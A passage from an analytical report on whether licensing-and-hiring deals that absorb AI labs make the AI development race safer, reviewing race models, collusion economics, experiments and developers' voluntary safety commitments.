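The pharmaceutical deals that cluster below the notification threshold support the first side, since they show that buyers with reason to fear review will adjust a deal to avoid it. Fridman notes that the Inflection deal was far above the monetary threshold, but Microsoft and Inflection did not file a notice. The funding studies of the largest buyers also support this side. The low prices for Inflection and Adept, Eisfeld's estimate and Kim's finding about new founders support the rescue account.

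The claim that payouts fund new labs is weaker for licensing-and-hiring deals than for ordinary acquisitions. Siegel Singh, who gives the PayPal example, notes that the money often goes to investors and selected staff, while the remaining employees get little. Investors can still put their share into other labs, but fewer employees can afford to found one.

The rescue argument is also incomplete, because closure is not the only alternative to a deal. Another company can fund a lab without taking its team. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and both remained separate developers, though more dependent on Nvidia. Adept might not have found such an investor, so the rescue account fits it better. Inflection had Microsoft and Nvidia among its shareholders and could probably have trained another generation of models, which makes the merger account stronger in its case.

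### Why AI labs are different

A promising AI method is much harder to suppress than a drug. A drug project depends on a patent, so a company that buys the patent and doesn't use it can keep everyone else from making that molecule for years. In AI, the knowledge is mostly in people's heads, the licences are usually non-exclusive, and the technology is out of date within months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that weaker patents and the importance of staff make it difficult to extend their analysis to technology companies.

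Drug companies, like AI labs, need a great deal of money before they can sell anything. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 million to $1 billion for developing a new drug, which is not far from what Inflection raised. Most of the companies in the other samples needed far less. A 7 per cent better chance of raising a first round of venture capital is therefore weak evidence about the chance of raising the $2 billion that Poolside needed for its chips.

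The same difference limits how far Kim's results apply to AI. The software engineers in his sample could leave the buyer and start a new company with a few computers. Researchers who leave Microsoft or Google also take their knowledge with them, but they need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and their former employers are among the companies best able to supply those chips.

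## Formal models: whether fewer competitors make a race safer

The effect of the number of AI developers on safety can't be tested by experiment, so arguments about it rest largely on mathematical models of races. In most of these models, developers take more risks when they have more competitors. In the best-known one, however, the number of competitors matters mainly because it affects the gap between the two leading teams. A licensing-and-hiring deal can narrow or widen that gap, depending on who hires the team.

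### How a rival limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

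A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works and 1 − *e* if a rival does, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat or cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win:

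payoff from accepting defeat = (1 − *e*) × *s*

payoff from overtaking ≈ *s* − Δ

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

A team further back would have to cut its safety even more to win, so it has no influence on the leader's choice.

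To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on ability and the less on cutting corners. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is µ ÷ (*n* + 1), because *n* random points divide the range into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length. Averaging the risk, 1 − *s*, over all possible gaps gives, when µ is at least as large as *e*,

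risk = 1 − µ ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*]

The last term corrects for gaps so wide that the leader is completely safe. With µ = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, the risk is 1 − 2/6 + 1/192 ≈ 67 per cent. The last column of the table below gives the results for fewer teams, and the other columns cover two cases in which the teams know less.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
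|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When nobody knows any team's capabilities, the number of teams itself affects safety. Each team then has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it was going to win anyway. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win anyway, so the same cut in safety adds less to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ ÷ (*en*).

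Adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weaker teams take most of the risks. An extra team adds pressure but also makes a weak team less likely to win, and the second effect can be larger if ability matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of 4.7 per cent for two teams, 3.1 per cent for three or four, 4.0 per cent for five and 6.4 per cent for six. Going from three teams to two would therefore make the race more dangerous. These risks are all low, though, so the exception applies where the race is already fairly safe.

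AI developers probably fall between the last two columns, because they can see how their rivals' released models score on public tests but can't see the models those rivals haven't released.

### Who hires the team

Three labs might have capabilities of 1.6, 1.2 and something much lower, with an enmity of 1. The leader's safety would then be 0.4 and the risk of disaster would be 60 per cent. The third lab could disappear in several ways.

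| What happens to the third lab | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| It closes and its staff leave the field | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The runner-up hires its team | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader hires its team | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 40% |

The number of labs falls from three to two in each of the last three rows, but the risk can rise, fall or stay the same.

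This is consistent with the averages. Removing one of five teams at random lowers the average risk by about 6 percentage points, from 67 to 61 per cent. Three times out of five, the removed team is not among the top two and the risk stays the same. When it is, the risk falls by about 15 points on average. The number of developers is therefore a rough proxy for the gap between the top two, and a poor one if the labs that disappear are usually well behind.

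Inflection was one of several labs trailing OpenAI in early 2024, so its departure probably did not change the gap. The companies that made the three deals of 2024 were all trying to catch up with OpenAI, so any advantage they gained from the hired teams would have made the race closer and, in this model, more dangerous. But Amazon never came near the top two, and Microsoft could not train frontier models until more than a year after its deal. Google's deal is the most likely to have made the race more dangerous, because Google put Noam Shazeer in joint charge of Gemini. That effect may have reversed when Shazeer left for OpenAI in 2026. However, nobody has measured capability on the model's scale, and one researcher can hardly be worth 0.2 on a scale that runs to 2.

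Deals can also change enmity. Microsoft, for example, would profit from an OpenAI victory because of its stake. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same value of *e*, but in the derivation only the challenger's enmity limits the leader. Suppose that the runner-up at 1.2 has an enmity of only 0.5 because it holds a stake in the leader. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. But a more hostile team further back may now limit the leader's safety instead. A third lab with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 1 would overtake the leader if the leader's safety were above 0.7, so the risk would be 30 per cent.

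By mid-September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of the other developers. If the model is right, the contest between those two companies determined most of the risk, and a deal among the others would have made little difference unless it produced a new runner-up.

### One careless team among many

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best move. In the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, they copy whatever has worked for others. Safe teams pay a cost and develop at normal speed. Unsafe teams are faster by a factor *s* but lose everything with probability *p*. (In this model *s* stands for speed, not safety.)

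In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way, the teams do better if all of them are safe than if none are, as long as *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe conduct spreads through a population of teams that race in groups of *N* only if

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the teams would all be better off safe whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent in races between two teams, 88 per cent for three, 92 per cent for four and 94 per cent for five. At risks between 33 per cent and these thresholds, the teams end up unsafe even though safety would be better for them all.

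A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team can win the race.

In this model, the number of competitors matters whatever their positions, but a single departure from a large field has little effect. Going from five teams to four lowers the threshold by about two percentage points, while going from five to two lowers it by 16. The 33 per cent figure does not show how much danger the public should accept, because the calculation counts only the teams' own gains and losses.

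Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with another model. In this model, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. A likely reason is that each competitor's chance of winning shrinks as the field grows, while a disaster would hurt it just as much. Only the most reckless competitor determines which levels of risk can persist, so what matters about an absorbed lab is whether it was the most reckless. Nothing suggests that Inflection, Adept or Character.AI was, although critics did complain about Inflection's safety work.

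### How soon someone succeeds

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and a standard result is that more rivals bring an earlier first success. In the simplest version, each lab has the same constant chance of success per year, independently of the others. If one lab working alone would need ten years on average, then

average time to first success with five labs = 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years

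average time to first success with four labs = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years

A licensing-and-hiring deal moves a lab's researchers to another developer. If they are as productive there as before, the four remaining labs make as much progress as the five did, and the average time to success stays at two years. If the researchers stopped working on AI instead, the average would rise by half a year, leaving more time for safety research.

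The truth could be in between, because doubling a lab's resources may not double its speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. If combining two equal labs works the same way, the combined lab is about 1.4 times as fast as either was alone. The average time is then 10 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 2.3 years, so the deal adds three months instead of six. The deal could even shorten the wait if the team had been short of chips and the buyer had plenty. But after Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI initially held the team back.

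Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to describing a licensing-and-hiring deal, because they assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed, and the risk rises. Consolidation can therefore make the race safer in some circumstances.

A deal also gives the buyer more resources, and in their model more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. The effect on the danger of its arrival depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms can expect to gain from developing it, while above that number they expect to lose but race anyway, because letting another firm develop it first seems worse. Extra resources raise the risk on one side of the critical number and lower it on the other, so the same deal could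 reduce the risk in a small industry and increase it in a larger one, or the reverse.

In Gan's own model, each lab decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole advantage but considers only its own share of the added danger. With more labs, that share is smaller and there are more rivals to take the prize from. The modelled chance of a catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

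Gan took the assumption of 75 per cent for three labs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so how the risk changes with the number of labs is more informative than its level. The risk stops rising after the fourth lab because every lab is then putting as much compute as it can into research. Losing one of five labs would therefore leave the risk unchanged, but losing one of three would lower it a lot. These results assume that a given pace is equally dangerous however many labs there are. If each lab also adds a danger of its own, the labs may individually race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still increases with every lab up to five. Both versions give each lab its own compute, so removing a lab from the model takes more out of the industry than a deal does.

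### Whether fewer labs can keep an agreement

In Gan's model, an agreement between labs reduces risk more than removing a competitor does. If three labs agree to the pace that is best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent, though a period of development that would otherwise last 18 months takes 69. If they can delay by no more than a year, the chance falls to 47 per cent, which is still lower than the 53 per cent for two labs racing freely. Having fewer developers might therefore help most by making an agreement easier to keep.

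Economists know a good deal about this from studying companies that keep prices high without a contract. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, start with *n* equal firms that share a profit of 1 in every period as long as they all hold back. A firm that breaks ranks takes the whole profit once, and after that nobody holds back and nobody earns anything extra. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. The firm keeps to the agreement if

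(1/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ 1

The sum in brackets equals 1 ÷ (1 − δ), so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Four firms need a weight of at least 0.75, and five need at least 0.80. If each firm has to check every other, the checks must cover 6 pairs with four firms and 10 with five. An inspector they all trusted would need to make only four or five inspections, one per firm.

Ordinary impatience would not prevent an agreement, since an interest rate of 10 per cent gives next year a weight of 0.91, which is enough even for ten firms. AI developers may have a stronger reason to discount the future, because one of them could get so far ahead that the agreement no longer matters. If they put the chance of this at 15 per cent a year, the weight falls to 0.91 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, so four developers could keep an agreement and five could not. But going from five developers to four makes an agreement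 possible only when that chance is between about 12 and 17 per cent, since below that range five could already keep one and above it even four could not.

How quickly developers detect a breach can matter more than how many developers there are. With a 10 per cent chance of a runaway lead, the yearly weight is about 0.82, which is enough for five developers if they notice a breach within a year. If a lab can hide a breach for 18 months, the effective weight falls to 0.82^1.5 ≈ 0.74, which is too low even for four.

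The threat of entry also weakens an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms that may face a newcomer in any period. If their formula is extended to four firms, a 25 per cent chance of entry per period raises the required weight from 0.75 to 0.80, which is also the weight required for five firms with no threat of entry. A deal that removes one developer but encourages investors to fund others could therefore leave an agreement no easier to keep.

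Unequal firms also find it harder to cooperate. A firm with a small share gains more by breaking the agreement and has less to lose afterwards, so a firm with a share *s* of the profit needs a weight of at least 1 − *s* to keep to it. Suppose the five American developers with the most compute shared the benefits of an agreement in proportion to their compute. SpaceXAI, with 10 per cent, would need a weight of 0.90. If it merged with Google DeepMind, the smallest of the four remaining developers would be Meta, with 16 per cent, and the required weight would fall to 0.84. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged instead, four developers would also remain, but SpaceXAI would still need 0.90.

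*Racing to the Precipice* implies that, in a race without an agreement, the risk is lowest when the leader is far ahead, so it is best if the leader hires the absorbed team. But the same hire makes the developers more unequal and an agreement harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) illustrates the advantage of equality by describing how two firms could slow down without government involvement while safety research catches up at a steady rate. If the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause. If one is behind, it always races, and the leader pauses only after building up a lead of its choosing over safety research.

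The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace. Both can be right. Knowing about capabilities helps a team decide when to cut corners, but it also lets the team check whether others are keeping an agreement, so secrecy is safer only if the developers have no agreement to check.

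A lab can also slow down alone and hope that others follow. Gan calculates that, starting from equal positions, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if

prize for winning ÷ value that a lab keeps even if it loses > *N* × (*N* − 2)

With two labs, any prize is enough to keep rivals from speeding up. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times what a losing lab keeps, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. This is one of the better arguments for having fewer developers, because it doesn't require anyone to trust anyone else.

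### One prize, equal teams and no outside pressure

Most of these results assume that one prize is worth far more than anything else the developers can earn. The prize can matter more than the number of competitors. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the five-team race, with µ still at 2 and all capabilities known, lowers the average risk from 67 to 45 per cent. Removing three of the five teams instead lowers it only slightly further, to 42 per cent. In Gan's model with three labs, making a head start count half as much lowers the risk to 49 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab.

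Businesses can switch between AI models, so selling them is not a contest with a single winner. An enmity of 1 is too high for ordinary commercial rivals. It may be realistic for developers who expect the first very powerful AI to give its owner lasting control, or who belong to hostile countries.

Developers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner must give half to causes that every developer values half as much as its own profits, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.67. With the leader at 1.6 and the runner-up at 1.2, the risk falls from 60 to 40 per cent. That is the same reduction as if the leader had hired the third lab's team, but no developer is weakened. Bova and colleagues find that developers would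 often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. The remaining problem is making the winner keep its promise.

Real developers also differ in influence. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the race of Han and colleagues on networks in which each player competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe conduct became much less common when a few players had many more connections than the rest, but hardly changed when everyone had the same number. The handful of frontier developers are closer to the second case because they all compete with each other, whereas the simulations had about a thousand players, most with only a few connections. The results are therefore weak evidence that the race would become safer if the deals concentrated talent in a few influential companies.

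Some models have only two players, so they can't be used to study how the number of developers affects safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both use such models. *Strategic Preemption* defends the choice as a description of the United States and China but concedes that private companies may make the real race larger. The idea that a distant third lab changes nothing also assumes that everyone involved calculates calmly, whereas lagging players took more risks in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

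Customers can discourage unsafe development if they learn about it, but only in a long race. In a typical example from Han and colleagues, the final prize of a short race is worth 100 per round and sales are worth 4, so losing customers hardly matters. In a long race, sales matter more than the prize. According to their formulas for a long race between two competitors, safe conduct spreads only when the risk of disaster is above 64 per cent if customers never learn who is unsafe. If customers have an even chance of finding out in each round, safe conduct spreads however small the risk is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can stop competition from reducing safety. So the number of developers should matter less if they expect to be selling AI for decades than if they expect one of them to win in two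 years.

Suppose the model of Armstrong and colleagues included a regulator that required every team to keep its safety at 0.5 or above. The runner-up then couldn't overtake a leader whose safety is below 0.5 + Δ without breaking the law. If the leader's capability is 1.6 and the runner-up's is 1.2, the leader can choose a safety of 0.9, and the risk falls from 60 to 10 per cent. If the runner-up has hired the third lab's team, the risk falls from 80 to 30 per cent. In both cases the leader can choose a safety above the legal minimum because it can rely on its rival to obey the law.

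If the rule applies only to the leader, it raises the risk to 90 per cent, because the leader has to keep its safety at 0.5 and the runner-up overtakes it by choosing a safety just under 0.1. Governments that see themselves in a race may not impose such rules at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China could weaken both safety regulation and developers' own precautions. In September 2026 the two leading developers were both American, so an American rule could have applied to both. A Chinese lab with a capability of 0.9 and no such rule would still limit the leader's safety to 0.7, for a risk of 30 per cent.

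## Experiments: how group size and relative position change behaviour

In the formal models, developers either work out their best move or copy whoever is doing well. Economists can check how people really behave by paying volunteers to play a simplified race or market. One recent experiment is about an AI race, but every race had two players. Most experiments that vary the number of players are about prices.

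### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the AI race experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others exceeded time limits or failed a comprehension test.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, a company could take a safe step, which moved it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. The company that got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

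Companies also earned more each round by taking unsafe steps. Each got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, in which it lost everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's steps that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

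In a nine-round race with a maximum of 60 per cent, a player can expect to earn

both always safe: 9 + 50 = 59 points

both always unsafe: (18 + 50) × 0.4 ≈ 27 points

one unsafe step against a rival who is always safe: (10.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.6 ÷ 9) ≈ 103 points

A player therefore gains by being slightly less safe than the rival, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. But the rival can catch up by taking an unsafe step too, and if both keep doing this, each ends up with about 27 points, less than half of what it would have earned if both had stayed safe.

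Participants chose the unsafe step 58 per cent of the time from the second round on. The share was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the 10 per cent group's higher rate of unsafe steps is not statistically significant.

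The rival's last move better predicted whether a player would take an unsafe step. In the simplest analysis that includes it, the odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. At those odds, a player with a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe step after a safe move by the rival would have a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. Part of this difference may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. Among players whose own last step was safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. When the analysis allows for each pair's general level of recklessness, that figure falls to 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

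The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A player's odds of taking an unsafe step fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead of their rival, but only if both players had just been safe. This effect was statistically significant in one of the four main analyses that included position. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to take another.

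Players also started level, so they could only get ahead by taking more unsafe steps than their rival. The leaders were therefore those who had been more reckless, which makes it hard to tell how leading affects behaviour. Real developers can also lead because they have better researchers or more chips.

Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how adding more would change behaviour. A setback also hurt only the company that suffered it, so players had no reason to worry about a disaster that would harm everyone. But if developers respond to their rivals' behaviour as the players did, a licensing-and-hiring deal that removes a careless lab would make the remaining labs safer too, while one that removes a careful lab might make them less safe.

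### How many sellers can hold back

Experiments on competing sellers have varied the number of players since the 1960s. Typically, each participant runs a firm and decides in every round how much to produce. The price falls as total production rises. Together they would earn most if everyone produced little, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. They usually can't talk, so they can only coordinate on low production by watching what the others do, which economists call tacit collusion.

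*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compares groups of two to five sellers over 25 rounds. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) covers groups of up to eight sellers, who chose prices instead of quantities. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) puts nine earlier studies on a common scale and reports a new experiment with 212 students. On this scale, 0 per cent means the sellers compete as much as theory predicts for selfish players in a single round, 100 per cent means they act like one monopolist, and a negative score means they compete even harder than predicted.

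| Experiment | 2 sellers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, quantities | 40% | 3% | 7% | −11% | – | – |
| Fonseca and Normann, prices, no talking | 50% | – | 6% | – | 2.5% | 1% |
| Horstmann, quantities | 63% | 40% | 28% | – | – | – |
| Horstmann, prices | 83% | 61% | 43% | – | – | – |

The clearest result is that collusion drops when the number of sellers rises from two to three. In the earlier studies taken together, pairs were 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than groups of three, depending on the measure.

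The effect of adding a fourth seller is less certain. In 2016, Horstmann found no significant gap between groups of three and four and concluded that they were equally competitive. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, concluded from experiments with 368 participants that collusion falls at each step from two to three to four sellers, whether or not the sellers are equal. The two findings are closer than these conclusions suggest, because groups of four in the 2016 analysis were also less collusive than groups of three, by 14 points. The standard error was 9.5 points, so that gap could have been chance.

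Market conditions matter about as much as the number of sellers. Horstmann's groups of four, who set prices, competed slightly less aggressively than Huck and colleagues' pairs, who chose quantities. Horstmann's sellers played 60 rounds instead of 25, sold imperfect substitutes, and saw every rival's price, output and profit after each round. More rounds are not enough by themselves. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four ever did so permanently.

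Fonseca and Normann found that sellers earned more when they could communicate, whatever the size of the group, and that the gain did not consistently rise or fall with group size. AI developers can talk to each other within the limits of antitrust law, so experiments without communication probably underestimate how well five or six of them could cooperate.

### Whether the number itself matters

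Adding a seller to a market also changes how much each seller gains by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated this effect from the effect of the number of sellers in an experiment with 360 people. Under the usual rules, the gain from jointly limiting output was 0.89 times the extra gain from cheating once with two sellers, and 0.64 times with four. Pairs produced 2 per cent more than the prediction for selfish players, and groups of four produced 30 per cent more.

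Hanaki and Masiliūnas then changed the rules so that a seller's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total output. This kept the ratio at 0.64 for groups of two, three and four. The effect of group size on average output disappeared. Pairs produced 2 per cent less than predicted, groups of three produced 1 per cent less, and groups of four produced exactly the predicted amount. The way the options were numbered had a larger effect than the number of sellers.

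Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a similar result from public goods games, in which people choose between keeping money and paying it into a pot that benefits the whole group. In 1988, Isaac and Walker found that people contributed less when groups grew from four to ten, but not if each person's return on a contribution stayed the same.

These results fit the formula of Ivaldi and colleagues, in which an extra firm weakens an agreement by making it more tempting to break. If that is the main reason small groups cooperate better, developers could get some of the same benefit without losing a competitor, for example by sharing the winner's profits or penalising anyone who breaks an agreement. But a licensing-and-hiring deal changes the number of developers and their incentives at the same time, so the experiments under the usual rules are the better guide to its total effect.

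Under the adjusted rules, choices varied more in both directions in pairs than in larger groups. Players in pairs held back in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 3.0 in groups of four, but they also chose very high output more often than their average output suggests. If a single reckless project is enough to cause a disaster, two developers with a good average record could still be more dangerous than four moderately careful ones.

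### From prices to safety

An agreement to limit risk is like an agreement to keep prices high in that each member is tempted to break it quietly, and the others can respond only if they notice. The sellers in Horstmann's experiment got a complete report on their rivals after every round. AI developers know much less about each other's safety work, so they would probably find restraint harder.

A price agreement harms customers, and governments try to break it up. An agreement to limit risk benefits the public, so governments might help to monitor it, a possibility that no experiment with secretive sellers allows for. However, developers have less reason to hold back than sellers do, because sellers who keep prices high collect the whole gain, while developers who avoid a disaster share the benefit with billions of people who pay them nothing. Public goods games are closer to safety in this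 respect, although everyone who benefits from the pot in those games is also a player.

The largest difference is that sellers in a price agreement can recover from a mistake. A seller who is undercut loses a little money and can respond in the next round, but a developer that discovers a breach too late may find that its rival has an unbeatable lead, or that a catastrophe has already happened. The AI race experiment captures part of this by awarding a single prize at the end, but its races were short and players could lose at most a few pounds.

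### Risk-taking in larger contests

A few experiments measure risk-taking directly while varying the number of rivals. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests between two players with contests between eight. In some, a better performance only improved a player's chance of winning, and in others the best performance won outright. Players were especially likely to take more risk when there were eight of them and small differences in performance decided the result. This supports the models in which a crowded race for one prize is more dangerous, but it suggests the number of rivals matters less if being slightly ahead doesn't guarantee a win.

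In the tournaments of Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015), participants also took less risk when either there were fewer contestants or they no longer learned what the previous winner had done. The winner's last decision strongly influenced the others, much as the rival's last step did in the AI race. If a careless developer releases the best model, others may copy its methods even if nobody has calculated that carelessness is an advantage.

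Some psychologists have found the opposite effect, that people compete harder when they have fewer competitors. *Competition, Fear of Retaliation, and Concern for Others* (Duke 2013), a student thesis, describes a 2009 study by Garcia and Tor that found this effect and a later experiment that found it unreliable when competing harder hurts other people. Competing harder is also not the same as taking more risk, so this is weak evidence about AI safety. Still, two companies that see each other as personal rivals might race harder than they would in a large field, a possibility that the models based on calculation leave out.

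### From six developers to five

Relative position matters in both the experiments and the formal models, though the experimental support is thin. In the AI race experiment, players who had been safe became somewhat more willing to take risks as they fell behind, but their position could not be varied separately from their past choices. Separating the two would require giving some players a head start at random.

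Hardly any of the evidence on group size comes from groups as large as the present set of frontier developers. Of the studies that Horstmann compared, only Huck and colleagues' included groups of five, and it had just six such groups. They scored 17 points lower than the groups of four, but the groups of four scored 3 points higher than the groups of three, so these differences may be mostly noise. In Fonseca and Normann's markets without communication, going from six sellers to four raised the score by only 3.5 points, from 2.5 to 6 per cent. If other markets varied as much as Horstmann's groups of four that competed on price, an experiment would need roughly a thousand groups of each size to reliably detect a difference that small. Going from six to five would presumably have an even smaller effect.

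These studies also compare separate groups, each with a fixed number of sellers. Horstmann excluded experiments with mergers so that the history of a merger would not affect the comparison. A licensing-and-hiring deal has such a history because the remaining developers have already raced against the absorbed lab, and one of them now employs its researchers.

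## The documented record of safety coordination among developers

AI companies have made several safety agreements since 2023, with between two and twenty members each. If smaller groups cooperate better, as most of the models and pricing experiments predict, the agreements with the fewest members should have been the strictest or lasted the longest. Members of the smaller groups have kept more of their promises, but they are also among the richest companies in the industry, and the largest group made the strictest promise.

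### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the announcement, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their commitments included looking for dangerous abilities in their models before release, sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and protecting unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

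The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for evidence in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies got no credit for keeping a commitment without publishing evidence of it, which may explain why eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

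The first seven signers averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Group size can't explain this gap, because all fifteen belonged to the same scheme once the eight had joined. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were closer to what the first seven already did.

Sixteen companies made a stricter promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. The White House commitments included no such promise. However, the companies chose their own thresholds, and no outside body had to approve them.

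Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Ten of the twelve were original signers. Mistral, Inflection, the Chinese company Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none, and METR didn't count IBM and Samsung's documents. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026.

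The frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what competitors already do.

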